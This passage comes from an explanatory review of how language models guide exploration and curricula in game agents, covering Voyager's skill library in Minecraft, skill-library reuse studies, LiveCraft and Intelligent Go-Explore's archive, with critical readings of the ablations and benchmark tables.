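Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, went back to asking a pretrained model, but with a different question. Before training, the model estimates how much learning each of 256 Craftax goals would help with the others, and whether the agent is ready to make progress on a goal it has never achieved. For goals with measured progress, the priority is roughly

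progress × (importance of the goal + α × expected benefit to other goals)

where α sets how much the expected benefit counts. The method helped most when the agent had to master one particular goal, including goals on which learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all 256 goals the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as building blocks. An estimate of this kind is easier to correct than a taste, because researchers can train on one goal and measure whether the others improve.

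Judgments of what is interesting can also come from a short program, which people can read, unlike Llama 2's weights. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a search for a program that scores how interesting a mathematical object is, with the aim of finding the one whose scores lead to the best long-term results.

### From one model's weights to another's policy

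In ELLM and Motif, the language model's weights and the prompt determine what is worth trying, code tracks what is new, and the learner's policy picks every action. During training, the policy learns to act on the language model's judgments. Motif uses Llama 2's answers to train a reward network, then uses that network's rewards to train the policy. The finished policy plays without Llama 2 or the reward network.

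Du and colleagues tested what a policy trained with ELLM had retained by freezing it and using it to guide new agents on seven Crafter tasks. The frozen policy chose half of the actions that a new agent would otherwise have picked at random, and Codex made no suggestions at this stage. ELLM was still the only method whose new agents had some success on all seven tasks, even in the version where the policy had never received a list of goals. A much smaller network now provided part of the guidance that had originally come from Codex's weights and the prompt.

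OMNI transfers less to its agent, which learns how to complete tasks but still has to be given them. The language model's judgments affect which skills the agent acquires, but the model and the curriculum code still choose the goals, much as the trained Go-Explore network depended on the archive for its destinations.

A language model's judgment is also hard to change once a policy has been trained on it. With Motif, this would require rewriting the prompt, having Llama 2 compare the 500,000 pairs again, and retraining both the reward network and the agent.

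## 2023 to 2026: Voyager and other Minecraft agents with skill libraries

In ELLM, Motif and OMNI, a language model guided the training of a second network. Voyager, the agent in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), has no second network, and the language model GPT-4 both chooses the goals and writes the programs that carry them out. Because GPT-4's weights stay fixed, Voyager stores what it learns as text, in lists of completed and failed tasks and in a skill library of programs that worked earlier, which it can retrieve and reuse.

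Voyager plays Minecraft, a three-dimensional world of blocks with no set goal. The game's tools form a progression called the tech tree. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. A player who skips a step gets nothing, so the order of goals matters a great deal.

### One cycle of Voyager

A cycle goes like this:

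1. The scaffold asks GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt contains the overall aim ("My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible"), the agent's inventory and surroundings, and the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 replies with a short phrase such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe".
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a general suggestion for doing the task. Another model turns this text and any feedback from the game into a vector, and the code retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions have the nearest vectors.
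3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task, with the five retrieved programs in its prompt.
4. The scaffold runs the program. It collects error messages and feedback from the game, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
5. A separate call to GPT-4 compares the task with the agent's new state and decides whether the task is done. If it isn't, GPT-4 also writes a critique.
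6. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the program using the errors, feedback and critique. After four failed rounds, the code adds the task to the failed list and moves on. After a success, it stores the program in the library, along with a description by GPT-3.5.

Stored programs can call one another. For example, a program that smelts iron first checks whether the agent has a furnace and, if not, calls another program to craft one.

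A skill library stores procedures, which still work in a new world where the places saved in an archive like Go-Explore's don't exist. But Voyager, unlike Go-Explore, cannot return to an earlier state, so if it has wandered into a desert, its next task starts there.

### Sixty-three items

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of code-writing each. It obtained 58 to 67 different items per run, and 63 on average. AutoGPT, a program that has GPT-4 split a goal into smaller ones, averaged 19. ReAct and Reflexion, two methods that prompt a language model to reason before it acts, never obtained more than five.

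The comparison between Voyager and AutoGPT counts rounds and doesn't adjust for the computation each round uses. A Voyager round includes an extra GPT-4 call to judge the result, which an AutoGPT round lacks, so some of Voyager's lead may come from using the model more.

The next table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind.

| | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
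|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager can make iron tools without its skill library. It took 29 rounds without the library and 21 with it, but that difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and for stone tools the version without the library was slightly faster. The diamond result is also weak evidence, because an agent with a one-in-three chance of making diamond tools would fail in all three runs about 30 percent of the time. The library's effect is clearer late in the run, when the version without it stops finding many new items.

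Wang and colleagues also tested whether the library was useful in a new world. They emptied the agent's inventory and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 rounds. GPT-4 split each task into steps for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
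| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Voyager without its library | 2 of 3 (36 rounds) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) |
| Voyager | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) |

AutoGPT went from no successes to four when it received programs that Voyager had written, so the programs were useful to another agent. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without any library. Both agents worked from steps planned by GPT-4, so the main remaining difference between them was probably how they judged whether a step was done. AutoGPT counts a step as done if its program runs without an error, even if the program achieves nothing. In this test the library mostly saved time, and checking the results seems to have mattered more.

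### Where Voyager's choices come from

| Decision point | What happens in Voyager | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | GPT-4 names the next task | Weights, under an aim and rules that people wrote |
| State to return to | The agent carries on from wherever it is | Human, by design |
| Action | GPT-4 writes a program, which calls ready-made functions | Weights, with functions that people wrote |
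| What to store | GPT-4 judges whether the program worked, and the code stores it if so | Weights, with a fixed rule |
| When to stop | A task ends on GPT-4's verdict or after four rounds, and a run after 160 | Weights and human |

Wang and colleagues randomized or removed several of these choices. They drew random goals from a list of 101 items that Voyager had already obtained in its own runs, so every goal was possible. The number of items found still fell by 93 percent, to about 4. An agent with no tools cannot get a diamond sword, and each task that was out of reach at the time used up four rounds.

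That is a large drop, but the random list was a weak baseline. A few lines of code could look up recipes and pick at random among the items the agent already has ingredients for. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain required GPT-4 and how much came from doing things in a feasible order. They also tried a list written by a person, which did worse than GPT-4. But that list had ten tasks leading to a diamond, so it was unlikely to produce 63 different items.

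Without the judge, the number of items fell by 73 percent, to about 17. Part of the loss came from wasted time. The agent had no signal that a task was done, so it spent four rounds on every task, including the easy ones, and only 40 tasks fitted into a run. The judge therefore decides when to stop a task as well as which skills enter the library. A program could judge a task like "mine 3 wood logs" by counting the logs. GPT-4 can judge any task it proposes, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as failing to recognise that string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

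Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Voyager in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code while GPT-4 still proposed the tasks and judged the results. Voyager with GPT-4 throughout found 5.7 times as many items, so sensible goals were of little use when the agent couldn't write the programs to reach them. Each condition had only three runs, as in the other experiments, but the difference is much larger than the variation between Voyager's runs.

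### What people supplied

The ablations did not remove the help that people had built into the system. GPT-4 did not have to choose key presses or steer around obstacles, because the scaffold provided functions for exploring in a direction, mining, crafting, smelting, fighting and using chests. A single call to the mining function makes the agent find blocks of the requested kind within 32 blocks, walk to them and collect them. The scaffold also listed nearby blocks, nearby creatures and the agent's possessions by name, so GPT-4 did not have to interpret images. When the agent died, it kept its inventory, whereas ordinary players drop what they are carrying.

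The prompts also included advice for GPT-4 to look for rare resources and upgrade its tools, along with the fact that iron ore is usually underground. The example answer for an agent with an empty inventory was to get a wood log, which is the right first move. Another instruction ruled out building and placing things because the judge couldn't verify such tasks from text, so the judge's weakness limited which tasks GPT-4 could propose.

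In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of help matters to current models. They split the usual progress through Minecraft into eight stages and scored agents by the percentage of checkpoints they passed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3 when it played from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse. With basic tools, which provide text descriptions and simple actions such as mining one block, it scored 51.2. With "macro" tools, which also find paths, gather ingredients and fight the final boss, it scored 98.9. Voyager's functions provide more help than the basic tools but less than the macro tools.

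Another of their experiments separates the text from the actions. It paused the game while the model was thinking. These are the scores of Claude Opus 5.5:

| | Keyboard and mouse | Basic tool actions |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text description | 38.6 | 81.0 |

Replacing the screenshots with text descriptions didn't help this model by itself, and neither did replacing the controls with tool actions, but the two changes together more than doubled its score. Each stage was run only once, and the pattern differed among the other models, one of which gained almost nothing from the tool actions. Still, the result suggests that experiments that change one part at a time can be misleading, because testing either change alone would have made it look worthless for this model.

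The macro tools helped far less outside the ordinary game. On 20 player-made maps of mazes, jumping courses and puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10.8 from the screen, 28.4 with basic tools and 39.6 with macro tools. Three other models scored less than 4 points higher with macro tools than with basic ones. The macro tools encode their developers' knowledge of how to survive in Minecraft, which was of little use in a maze. A model's own knowledge of the game could have the same limitation.

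### Discovery or recall

People have written a vast number of Minecraft guides, and GPT-4 very probably trained on many of them. Wang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 look things up in a Minecraft wiki, but considered this optional because the model already understood the game well. When GPT-4 proposes a stone pickaxe after a wooden one, it may simply be following a route that thousands of players have described.

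*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep*, a 2023 paper on an earlier Minecraft agent, tested how well a model could predict the recipes for Minecraft's items before play began. The model was Codex, which also suggested goals in ELLM, and it was given a few example recipes. It named the right ingredients for 66 percent of all items and 81 percent of the 37 items in the tool part of the tech tree. When the quantities also had to be right, the figures were 55 and 69 percent. The tool items are more common, so higher accuracy on them would be expected if the predictions came from things people had written.

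GPT-4 sometimes gave Voyager the task of crafting a "copper sword" or "copper chestplate", items that did not exist in the game then. It may have extended the pattern of iron and gold swords to copper, or it may have drawn on text about modified versions of the game. Either way, nothing the agent had seen in its world suggested that such a sword was possible.

A guess like this can be good exploration if the agent learns from the failure. In an unfamiliar game, it would be sensible to try a copper sword after making an iron one. But Voyager's scaffold made it difficult to learn from the failure, because it listed failed tasks under a heading that described them as too hard. GPT-4 had no clear sign that a copper sword was impossible rather than just beyond its present skills. The game gave much better feedback when GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, another invented item. GPT-4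 received an error message saying that no such item existed, and made a wooden axe instead.

Voyager had to learn some things by playing, such as where the nearest iron was in a randomly generated world and whether a program it had just written would run. Its exploration combined these local facts with general knowledge from GPT-4's weights. The ablations don't separate the effects of the two, because every version of the agent played a game that GPT-4 already knew.

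DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds by reinforcement learning, with no language model and no recordings of human play. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to learn how to act. Wang and colleagues list DreamerV3 as learning from frequent rewards, so people still guided it to some extent. It also needed a large amount of experience, while Voyager made its one set of diamond tools after 102 rounds of prompting. The knowledge in GPT-4's weights therefore spared Voyager a great deal of trial and error, though the two agents' controls differ too much for an exact comparison.

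Other agents built on language models received more help with the game than Voyager did. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) places Ghost in the Minecraft and JARVIS-1 among the systems whose builders added Minecraft-specific planners, knowledge, memory or skills. Ghost in the Minecraft, like Voyager, worked from an explicit description of the game's state. JARVIS-1 planned from screen images and stored its memories as both images and text. Success with these additions is even weaker evidence of how the models would cope with an unknown game, which is why the designers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark later invented games that no guide covers.

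### Do agents reuse the skills they store?

A skill library is useful only if the agent reuses the skills in it. Wang and colleagues report that the five retrieved skills included the right one 96.5 percent of the time, but they don't report how often GPT-4 then used it. Studies of similar systems in mathematics found that such use was rare.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems that build libraries. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proven results that might help with later problems. About 6 percent of its more than 20,000 lemmas appeared in the prompts that led to finished proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two different proofs. TroVE, which writes Python functions to answer mathematics questions, ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them a total of three times in 3,201 questions.

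Both systems had nevertheless beaten methods without a library. To find out why, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems. It solved only one fewer problem in a sample of 12. They also stopped TroVE from importing stored functions but still gave it 15 attempts at each question. Its accuracy rose in three of the four areas of mathematics they tested. They suggested that the original gains came from correcting failed attempts and from voting among many answers.

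The LEGO-Prover paper had already said that many stored skills can't be reused directly but are helpful as examples to imitate. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of a lemma would have to change for it to appear in a proof. The proofs did resemble the lemmas in their prompts more than other lemmas from the library, so the model was borrowing from them. But a lemma that was useful for one proof was rarely useful for a second, and the lemmas in the prompts were no more likely than the others to resemble parts of two proofs. LEGO-Prover seems to have written most of its lemmas for only one problem each.

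The 2025 study also found a simpler explanation for the gains, which is that LEGO-Prover used more computation. Each of its attempts used about six times as much as an attempt by the simpler method, or 14 times as much with one model. With GPT-4o and an equal number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 percent of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1 percent. With an equal computation budget, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 percent, and its advantage disappeared. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) came to the same conclusion about TroVE.

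These results don't transfer directly to Voyager. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics problems may offer little opportunity for reuse, because they are diverse and standard software already covers the parts they share. Minecraft tasks overlap much more, since nearly every tool starts with wood. Unequal computation is also less of a concern than with LEGO-Prover, which ran extra processes to improve its library. Voyager had the same number of rounds with and without its library, though the retrieved programs made its prompts longer. AutoGPT's four successes with the borrowed library are hard to explain unless the programs helped. But the published results don't show whether GPT-4 called the stored programs, imitated them or mostly ignored them.

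### Skills written by people and by models

By 2026, skill libraries had spread beyond games. A "skill" is now often a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested such folders on 87 tasks from areas such as software, finance and natural science. Skills that people had written or selected raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

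On three of these combinations, the agents also had to write their own skills before starting the task. This lowered their success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skills, whereas skills written by humans had raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Li and colleagues looked through the records and found that rates fell because some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing skills and had too little left for the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently.

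The important difference may be that Voyager stores a program after it has run and passed a check, while these agents wrote their advice in advance. *Skill∞* (2026) gives this reading some support. Its method starts from a generic skill and optimizes it automatically. On the same benchmark, agents succeeded 60.7 percent of the time with optimized skills, 56.4 percent with human skills, 45.5 percent with no skills and 42.9 percent with skills that the model wrote without this process. The comparison with human skills isn't quite even, because the optimized skills were specific to a task, whereas SkillsBench requires human skills to apply to a whole class of problems. The gap between the two kinds of machine-written skill is more telling, since it suggests that a model can write useful skills if something improves them before use.

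### Beating the dragon without a supplied library

The closest thing Minecraft has to an ending is defeating the Ender Dragon, which requires a long series of steps across three dimensions of the game. In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues reported that a team of four agents, each running Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had defeated the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents started in a random world on the Easy setting. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

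The agents had much less game-specific scaffolding than Voyager. Faldor and colleagues gave them Mineflayer, the programming library that Voyager's functions also use, which has ready-made pathfinding. They added one paragraph stating the objective and general instructions that would suit any task, including to check results, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. The agents had no separate prompt for proposing the next task and no fixed rule for deciding which programs to keep. People chose the final goal, and the agents' model made nearly all the smaller choices that Voyager's designers had divided among several prompts.

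The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs, and this time there are published figures on reuse for two of them. One, which works around a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, appears in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total. The other, which stops leftover code from an earlier program, appears in 1,519, more than half. So agents in Minecraft do reuse code they have written, at least now, but both of these functions deal with quirks of the software rather than mining or fighting. They may have been worth keeping because agents need them all the time and can't have learned them from a player's guide.

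The run also gives more detail on recall and discovery. To find the underground portal that leads to the dragon, one agent threw a special object that flies towards the portal, then threw another from a different place. It recorded their paths and calculated where they crossed, which was 43 metres from the portal room. Players know this trick well, but the location was new. The agents were slower to apply common knowledge when fighting the dragon. Players also know well that ten crystals in the arena keep restoring the dragon's health, yet about 21 hours passed before an agent pointed this out and worked out how to reach the crystals. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft from training, but evidently the agents didn't always use that knowledge when they needed it.

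Mineflayer still gave the agents information that a human player lacks, such as blocks hidden behind rock and the dragon's internal state. There was only one run, with nothing removed or randomized, so we can't tell whether the helper functions, the shared notes or the use of four agents produced the result.

When a scaffold leaves more decisions to the model, poor performance on one can hide good performance on the others. Voyager's code kept prompting GPT-4 for tasks until the rounds ran out. LiveCraft lets the model quit, and GPT-6 Astra ended all 16 of its screen-based attempts at the survival stages early, while reporting that the goal was incomplete. Xie and colleagues also gave each model ten hours to play the whole game from the beginning. With basic tools and a game that kept running between moves, GPT-6 Astra stopped after half an hour and scored 7.9. When the game paused between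 moves, GPT-6 Astra used the full ten hours and scored 43.4, within the range of the other three models' scores.

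## 2024: Intelligent Go-Explore gives the archive's decisions to a language model

Voyager let GPT-4 decide what to attempt next, but the agent could never return to an earlier state. Go-Explore could return to saved states, but it picked them with a formula and then acted at random. Intelligent Go-Explore (IGE), built by Lu and colleagues, keeps Go-Explore's archive and has a language model choose which saved state to return to and what to do from there.

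Intelligent Go-Explore gives the archive's decisions to a language model mainly because rules for recognising a new place are even harder to write for text games than for Atari. If a game describes a pantry with some flour on a shelf, nobody knows beforehand whether the flour will matter.

### The loop and its prompts

People set two numbers in advance, the number of returns to the archive and the number of actions after each return. The algorithm then runs like this:

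1. The code puts the starting state in the archive.
2. The model receives a numbered list of the archived states and replies with the number of the one to return to. The code reloads that state.
3. The model picks an action. Its prompt contains the current state and the actions the agent has already tried there.
4. The code carries out the action and adds it to the list of actions tried in that state.
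5. The model decides whether the resulting state goes into the archive.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the actions for this visit run out, and the code goes back to step 2. After the last return, it outputs the best sequence of actions it has found.

The prompts for these steps are short. The step 2 prompt is the list and the sentence "Select the most promising state." The step 3 prompt ends with "Output the next action." In step 5 the model judges whether the state is "interestingly new", which the prompt defines as new and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone. In the text games, where the archive grows quickly, the code first stores every state, and the model then deletes those that are out of date, fully explored or less advanced than a similar one.

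A longer system prompt comes before all of these. It describes the game and contains the sentence "You will be prompted to perform systematic exploration in the style of Go-Explore." So people, not GPT-4 (the model in most of the tests), came up with the strategy of saving states and returning to them. They built it into the code and also described it in the prompt. GPT-4 had probably trained on text about the original Go-Explore too, so the name alone may have given it some guidance. Lu and colleagues did not test the loop without the sentence that names Go-Explore.

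| Decision point | What happens in IGE | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prompt states the task, such as finding a coin | Human |
| State to return to | The model picks one from the archive | Weights |
| Action | The model picks one, given a list of those already tried | Weights, with a record kept by the code |
| What to store | The model accepts new states or deletes old ones | Weights |
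| When to stop | A visit ends after a fixed number of actions, and a run after a fixed number of returns | Human, with the code keeping count |

Lu and colleagues allowed between 1 and 10 actions per visit, setting the number for each game according to how many steps it usually takes to make reasonable progress, so the system relied on some human knowledge of the games. In *LLM-First Search* (2025), the model makes this choice too, deciding at each step whether to continue on the current path or leave it. If it leaves, the code jumps to the stored alternative with the highest value, based on the model's earlier estimates.

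### Making 24 from four numbers

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to get 24, using each once. A state is the list of numbers that remain. The code lists every possible operation with its result, so the model never has to calculate anything.

Suppose GPT-4 is given 4, 9, 10 and 13 and begins with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. These can't make 24, and if GPT-4 recognizes this, it leaves the state out of the archive. The visit continues until GPT-4 has used its three operations, and then the code presents the archive again. GPT-4 returns to the starting numbers, where the prompt now lists 4 + 9 as already tried. It picks 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13, then 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4 and 6, and finishes with 6 × 4 = 24. If it had got only the last step wrong, it could have returned straight to 4 and 6, provided it had stored that state.

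Lu and colleagues tested IGE on 100 hard puzzles, allowing 150 operations per puzzle in 50 visits of three, and it solved them all. On average it was 70.8 percent faster than depth-first search, a simple procedure that follows one line of operations to its end before backing up. With the same number of operations, GPT-4 without an archive solved 70 percent of the puzzles. ReAct and Reflexion, prompting methods that were also compared with Voyager, solved 82 and 83 percent. All three later stopped improving, and depth-first search overtook them.

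"Faster" here refers to the number of operations, not computing time. Each puzzle has at most 1,152 sequences of operations, and an ordinary program can try them all almost instantly, whereas IGE cost about a dollar per puzzle in fees. The test is still useful because it measures how well GPT-4 picks operations.

### Grid worlds and text games

BabyAI, the grid world that OMNI also used, is a better test because the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Lu and colleagues gave each method 250 steps per run and ran each task 25 times. GPT-4o received text such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left" in one version and images in the other. The table gives success rates in percent, text first, then images.

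| Task | Random actions | GPT-4o alone | ReAct | IGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 72 | 96 / 68 | 96 / 84 | 100 / 96 |
| Pick up an object | 42 | 84 / 24 | 92 / 12 | 92 / 60 |
| Pick up one object, then go to another | 50 | 80 / 12 | 84 / 4 | 92 / 60 |
| Open a locked door | 2 | 36 / 0 | 64 / 0 | 64 / 8 |
| Put one object next to another | 6 | 12 / 8 | 48 / 8 | 84 / 52 |

With text, the archive made a large difference only on the last task. On the locked-door task, IGE did no better than ReAct. An earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning for 1.5 million steps did about as well as IGE on the two easiest tasks but reached only 4 percent on the last.

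With images, GPT-4o alone and ReAct did worse than random actions on both tasks that involve picking something up. Their directedness was negative, like that of the maze agent that usually takes the wrong door. IGE used the same model and reached 60 percent on both tasks, which is not far above the 42 and 50 percent that random actions achieved. A bad series of moves does much less harm with reloading, since the agent loses at most ten steps before it can start again from a better place.

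TextWorld generates text adventures in which the player types commands such as "go east". Lu and colleagues used three of its games, again with 25 runs each. In Treasure Hunter, the agent has to find an object that may be behind locked doors. In the Cooking Game, it has to find a recipe, collect the ingredients and prepare them correctly. In Coin Collector, it only has to find a coin in a maze.

| Game | Steps | Random actions | GPT-4o alone | ReAct | Reflexion | IGE |
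|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure Hunter | 120 | 0% | 64% | 84% | 80% | 96% |
| Cooking Game | 240 | 0% | 40% | 56% | 52% | 92% |
| Coin Collector | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

Coin Collector produced the most striking result. The maze has 40 rooms, the coin is 20 moves from the start, and an attempt ends after 25 moves. An agent without an archive has five attempts, each with almost no room for error, because even a short dead end uses two moves, one in and one out. IGE returned to the archive after every move, so a wrong turn used only one.

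Lu and colleagues observed that IGE's search resembled breadth-first search, which tries everything near the start before going deeper. GPT-4o chose rooms with untried exits and deleted rooms it had exhausted, so it almost always found the shortest path. Much of this behaviour, which they describe as emergent, follows from how people set up the game. The code allowed one move per visit and kept a list of the exits already tried, and the prompt for cleaning up the archive included an instruction to delete fully explored states.

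An ordinary breadth-first search program would probably have done just as well if it could also reload states. If the maze has no loops, its 40 rooms have 39 connections, and trying each connection from both ends takes 78 moves, which is within the limit of 125. Lu and colleagues compared IGE with such programs on the Game of 24 but not on Coin Collector. The result of 88 percent against 0 is therefore strong evidence that the archive helps, but only weak evidence about GPT-4o's judgment.

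### Replacing one choice at a time

Lu and colleagues tested which choices mattered by making one change at a time: randomizing the model's picks of states, randomizing its picks of actions, having the code store every state, or removing the list of actions already tried. They also ran a version of classic Go-Explore that picks states by how often it has visited them. The table gives success rates in percent, based on 100 puzzles for the Game of 24 and 25 runs for each of the other tasks.

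| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, put next to | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IGE | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Every state stored | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three changes | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No list of actions tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Of the model's three choices, the choice of action mattered most on every task. In the Cooking Game, random actions never produced a meal. The agent has to cut and cook up to five ingredients as the recipe specifies, and one wrong cooking method loses the game. The game resembles the maze with thirty doors in each room, where picking the right door matters more than picking the right room to return to.

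On the Game of 24, however, the list of tried operations, a simple record kept by the code, helped more than all three of GPT-4's choices together. With all three choices made at random, the agent still solved 61 percent of the puzzles, but with GPT-4 choosing and no list, it solved only 33 percent. Presumably GPT-4 kept picking the same operations whenever it returned to the same numbers. The list mattered less in the larger worlds, where the agent reaches many more states and returns to each less often.

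The evidence for the other two choices is weaker. GPT-4's choice of state made a clear difference only on BabyAI, and its filtering made a clear difference only on the other two tasks. On BabyAI, the full system succeeded in 21 of 25 runs and the version that stored everything succeeded in 16, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

These two choices also overlap. Filtering reduced the average archive from 203.5 states to 25.5 on BabyAI, from 22.4 to 4.4 in the Cooking Game, and only from 18.5 to 15.6 on the Game of 24. Once the model has cut the Cooking Game archive to four or five states, a random pick from them is probably a decent one. This may be why returning to random states hurt performance so little there.

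An archive was not enough by itself on BabyAI, where IGE with random returns scored 48 percent, the same as ReAct, which has no archive.

None of the experiments compared GPT-4 with a good hand-written rule for the task. Lu and colleagues say that designing such rules for detailed text would take a lot of time. But the Cooking Game awards points along the way (17 in one successful run), so one obvious rule would be to return to the state with the highest score. Classic Go-Explore was also at a disadvantage, because its designers meant it to run for millions or billions of steps and here it had at most 250. Its low scores show that GPT-4 saves many steps, but the older method might still have solved the tasks eventually.

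### Why the separate drops do not add up

The separate drops on BabyAI cannot be shares of the system's success, because they add up to more than its full score of 84. Random actions lowered the score by 60 points, random returns by 36 and storing everything by 20, for a total of 116. All three changes together lowered it by only 80.

The total is too high because some runs need several good choices at once. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 mazes, and each solved maze required both a good choice of room and a good choice of door. Randomizing the choice of room loses all 80, and so does randomizing the choice of door. The two drops add up to 160, although the agent had only 80 successes to lose.

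The sum can also be too low. Suppose that choosing either rooms or doors well is enough to solve those 80 mazes. Randomizing only one choice then loses none of them, because the other makes up for it, but the agent would fail if both were random.

Multiplying the separate effects of the changes fits IGE's results better than adding them, as it did in the forty-room maze. On the Game of 24, the three changes made individually leave 68, 96 and 93 percent of the original success rate. Multiplying these gives 61 percent, which is what the version with all three changes scored. On BabyAI the same calculation predicts 10 percent, or two or three successes in 25 runs. The measured 4 percent is one success, which is consistent with that prediction. The calculation is uninformative for the Cooking Game, because random actions alone reduce the score to zero.

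Each of the three choices can be made by the model or by its replacement, so there are eight possible versions of the system. Lu and colleagues reported five and left out the three with exactly two replacements. The version in which GPT-4 chooses the actions while the code returns to random states and stores everything would have been especially informative, because it would have shown what GPT-4's actions can achieve with an archive that involves no judgment. Formal methods for dividing credit among parts rely on such combinations.

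### Other models and plainer prompts

Lu and colleagues also ran the Game of 24 with two other language models. The figures are again the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Alone | ReAct | Reflexion | IGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70 | 82 | 83 | 100 |
| Llama 3 400B | 44 | 68 | 54 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24 | 58 | 80 | 86 |

The models scored between 24 and 70 percent on their own and between 86 and 100 percent inside IGE's loop, so the loop removed most of the difference between them. Part of this narrowing comes from the scale, since no score can exceed 100 percent and random choices inside the loop already reach 61 percent.

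The weaker GPT-3.5 did not benefit from the loop in the same way. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it solved 57 percent of the puzzles, no better than random choices, and it never succeeded on the BabyAI task or in the Cooking Game, where GPT-4 had reached 84 and 92 percent. The loop evened out differences only among models that were already capable enough for the task.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues removed hints from the prompts. They deleted the worked examples for the Game of 24, including a solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13. They also deleted the advice for BabyAI not to repeat actions that have no effect, and two hints for the Cooking Game, including one about matching the colours of ingredients. The last column gives the best result of any other method with the shortened prompt.

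| Task | IGE, original prompt | IGE, fewer hints | Best other method, fewer hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| BabyAI, put next to | 84% | 68% | 24% |
| Cooking Game | 92% | 72% | 48% |

IGE kept its lead without the deleted hints, so its advantage did not come from them. But the remaining prompts still contained guidance. The one for the Cooking Game explained which appliance to use for grilling, frying and roasting, and when to cut the food.

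### What the tests leave open

All the tests ran in deterministic simulators where the code could reload any state. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a customer's file can't reload the state it was in before. Lu and colleagues suggest putting the actions that led to an earlier state into the prompt so that the model can repeat them, but they did not test this.

Intelligent Go-Explore (IGE) was also meant to let a language model recognise lucky discoveries that no programmer had anticipated. None of the experiments measures that ability. Every task had a stated goal, and a filter can help just by removing clutter and keeping the prompts short. An open-ended world would be a better test, but the archive could become a problem there because IGE compares each new state with everything already archived.

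The models tested are also from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might keep track of what it has tried without a list, which would reduce the scaffold's contribution. It might also make better use of the archive, which would increase the gap between IGE and an agent without an archive. The published results don't show which effect would be larger.

### GLoW: remembering whole attempts

A state in IGE's archive shows where the agent got to, but not how it got there or why it failed to get further. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, added this information. Their agent, GLoW, keeps an archive of states and also stores the five most successful attempts in full. It ranks attempts by the highest score reached at any point:

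v = max over t of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t. An attempt that earns 40 points and then loses 10 still counts as 40.

The language model reads the five attempts and writes an analysis of what the agent has reached, where it keeps getting stuck and what might lie beyond. When the model picks a state to return to, its prompt contains this analysis along with each state's score and number of visits. This information is meant to help it weigh what the agent has achieved from a state against what it might still achieve. In the adventure game Zork1, for example, several good attempts ended at a troll in a cellar. The cellar had produced few points, but getting past the troll might open up a new area.

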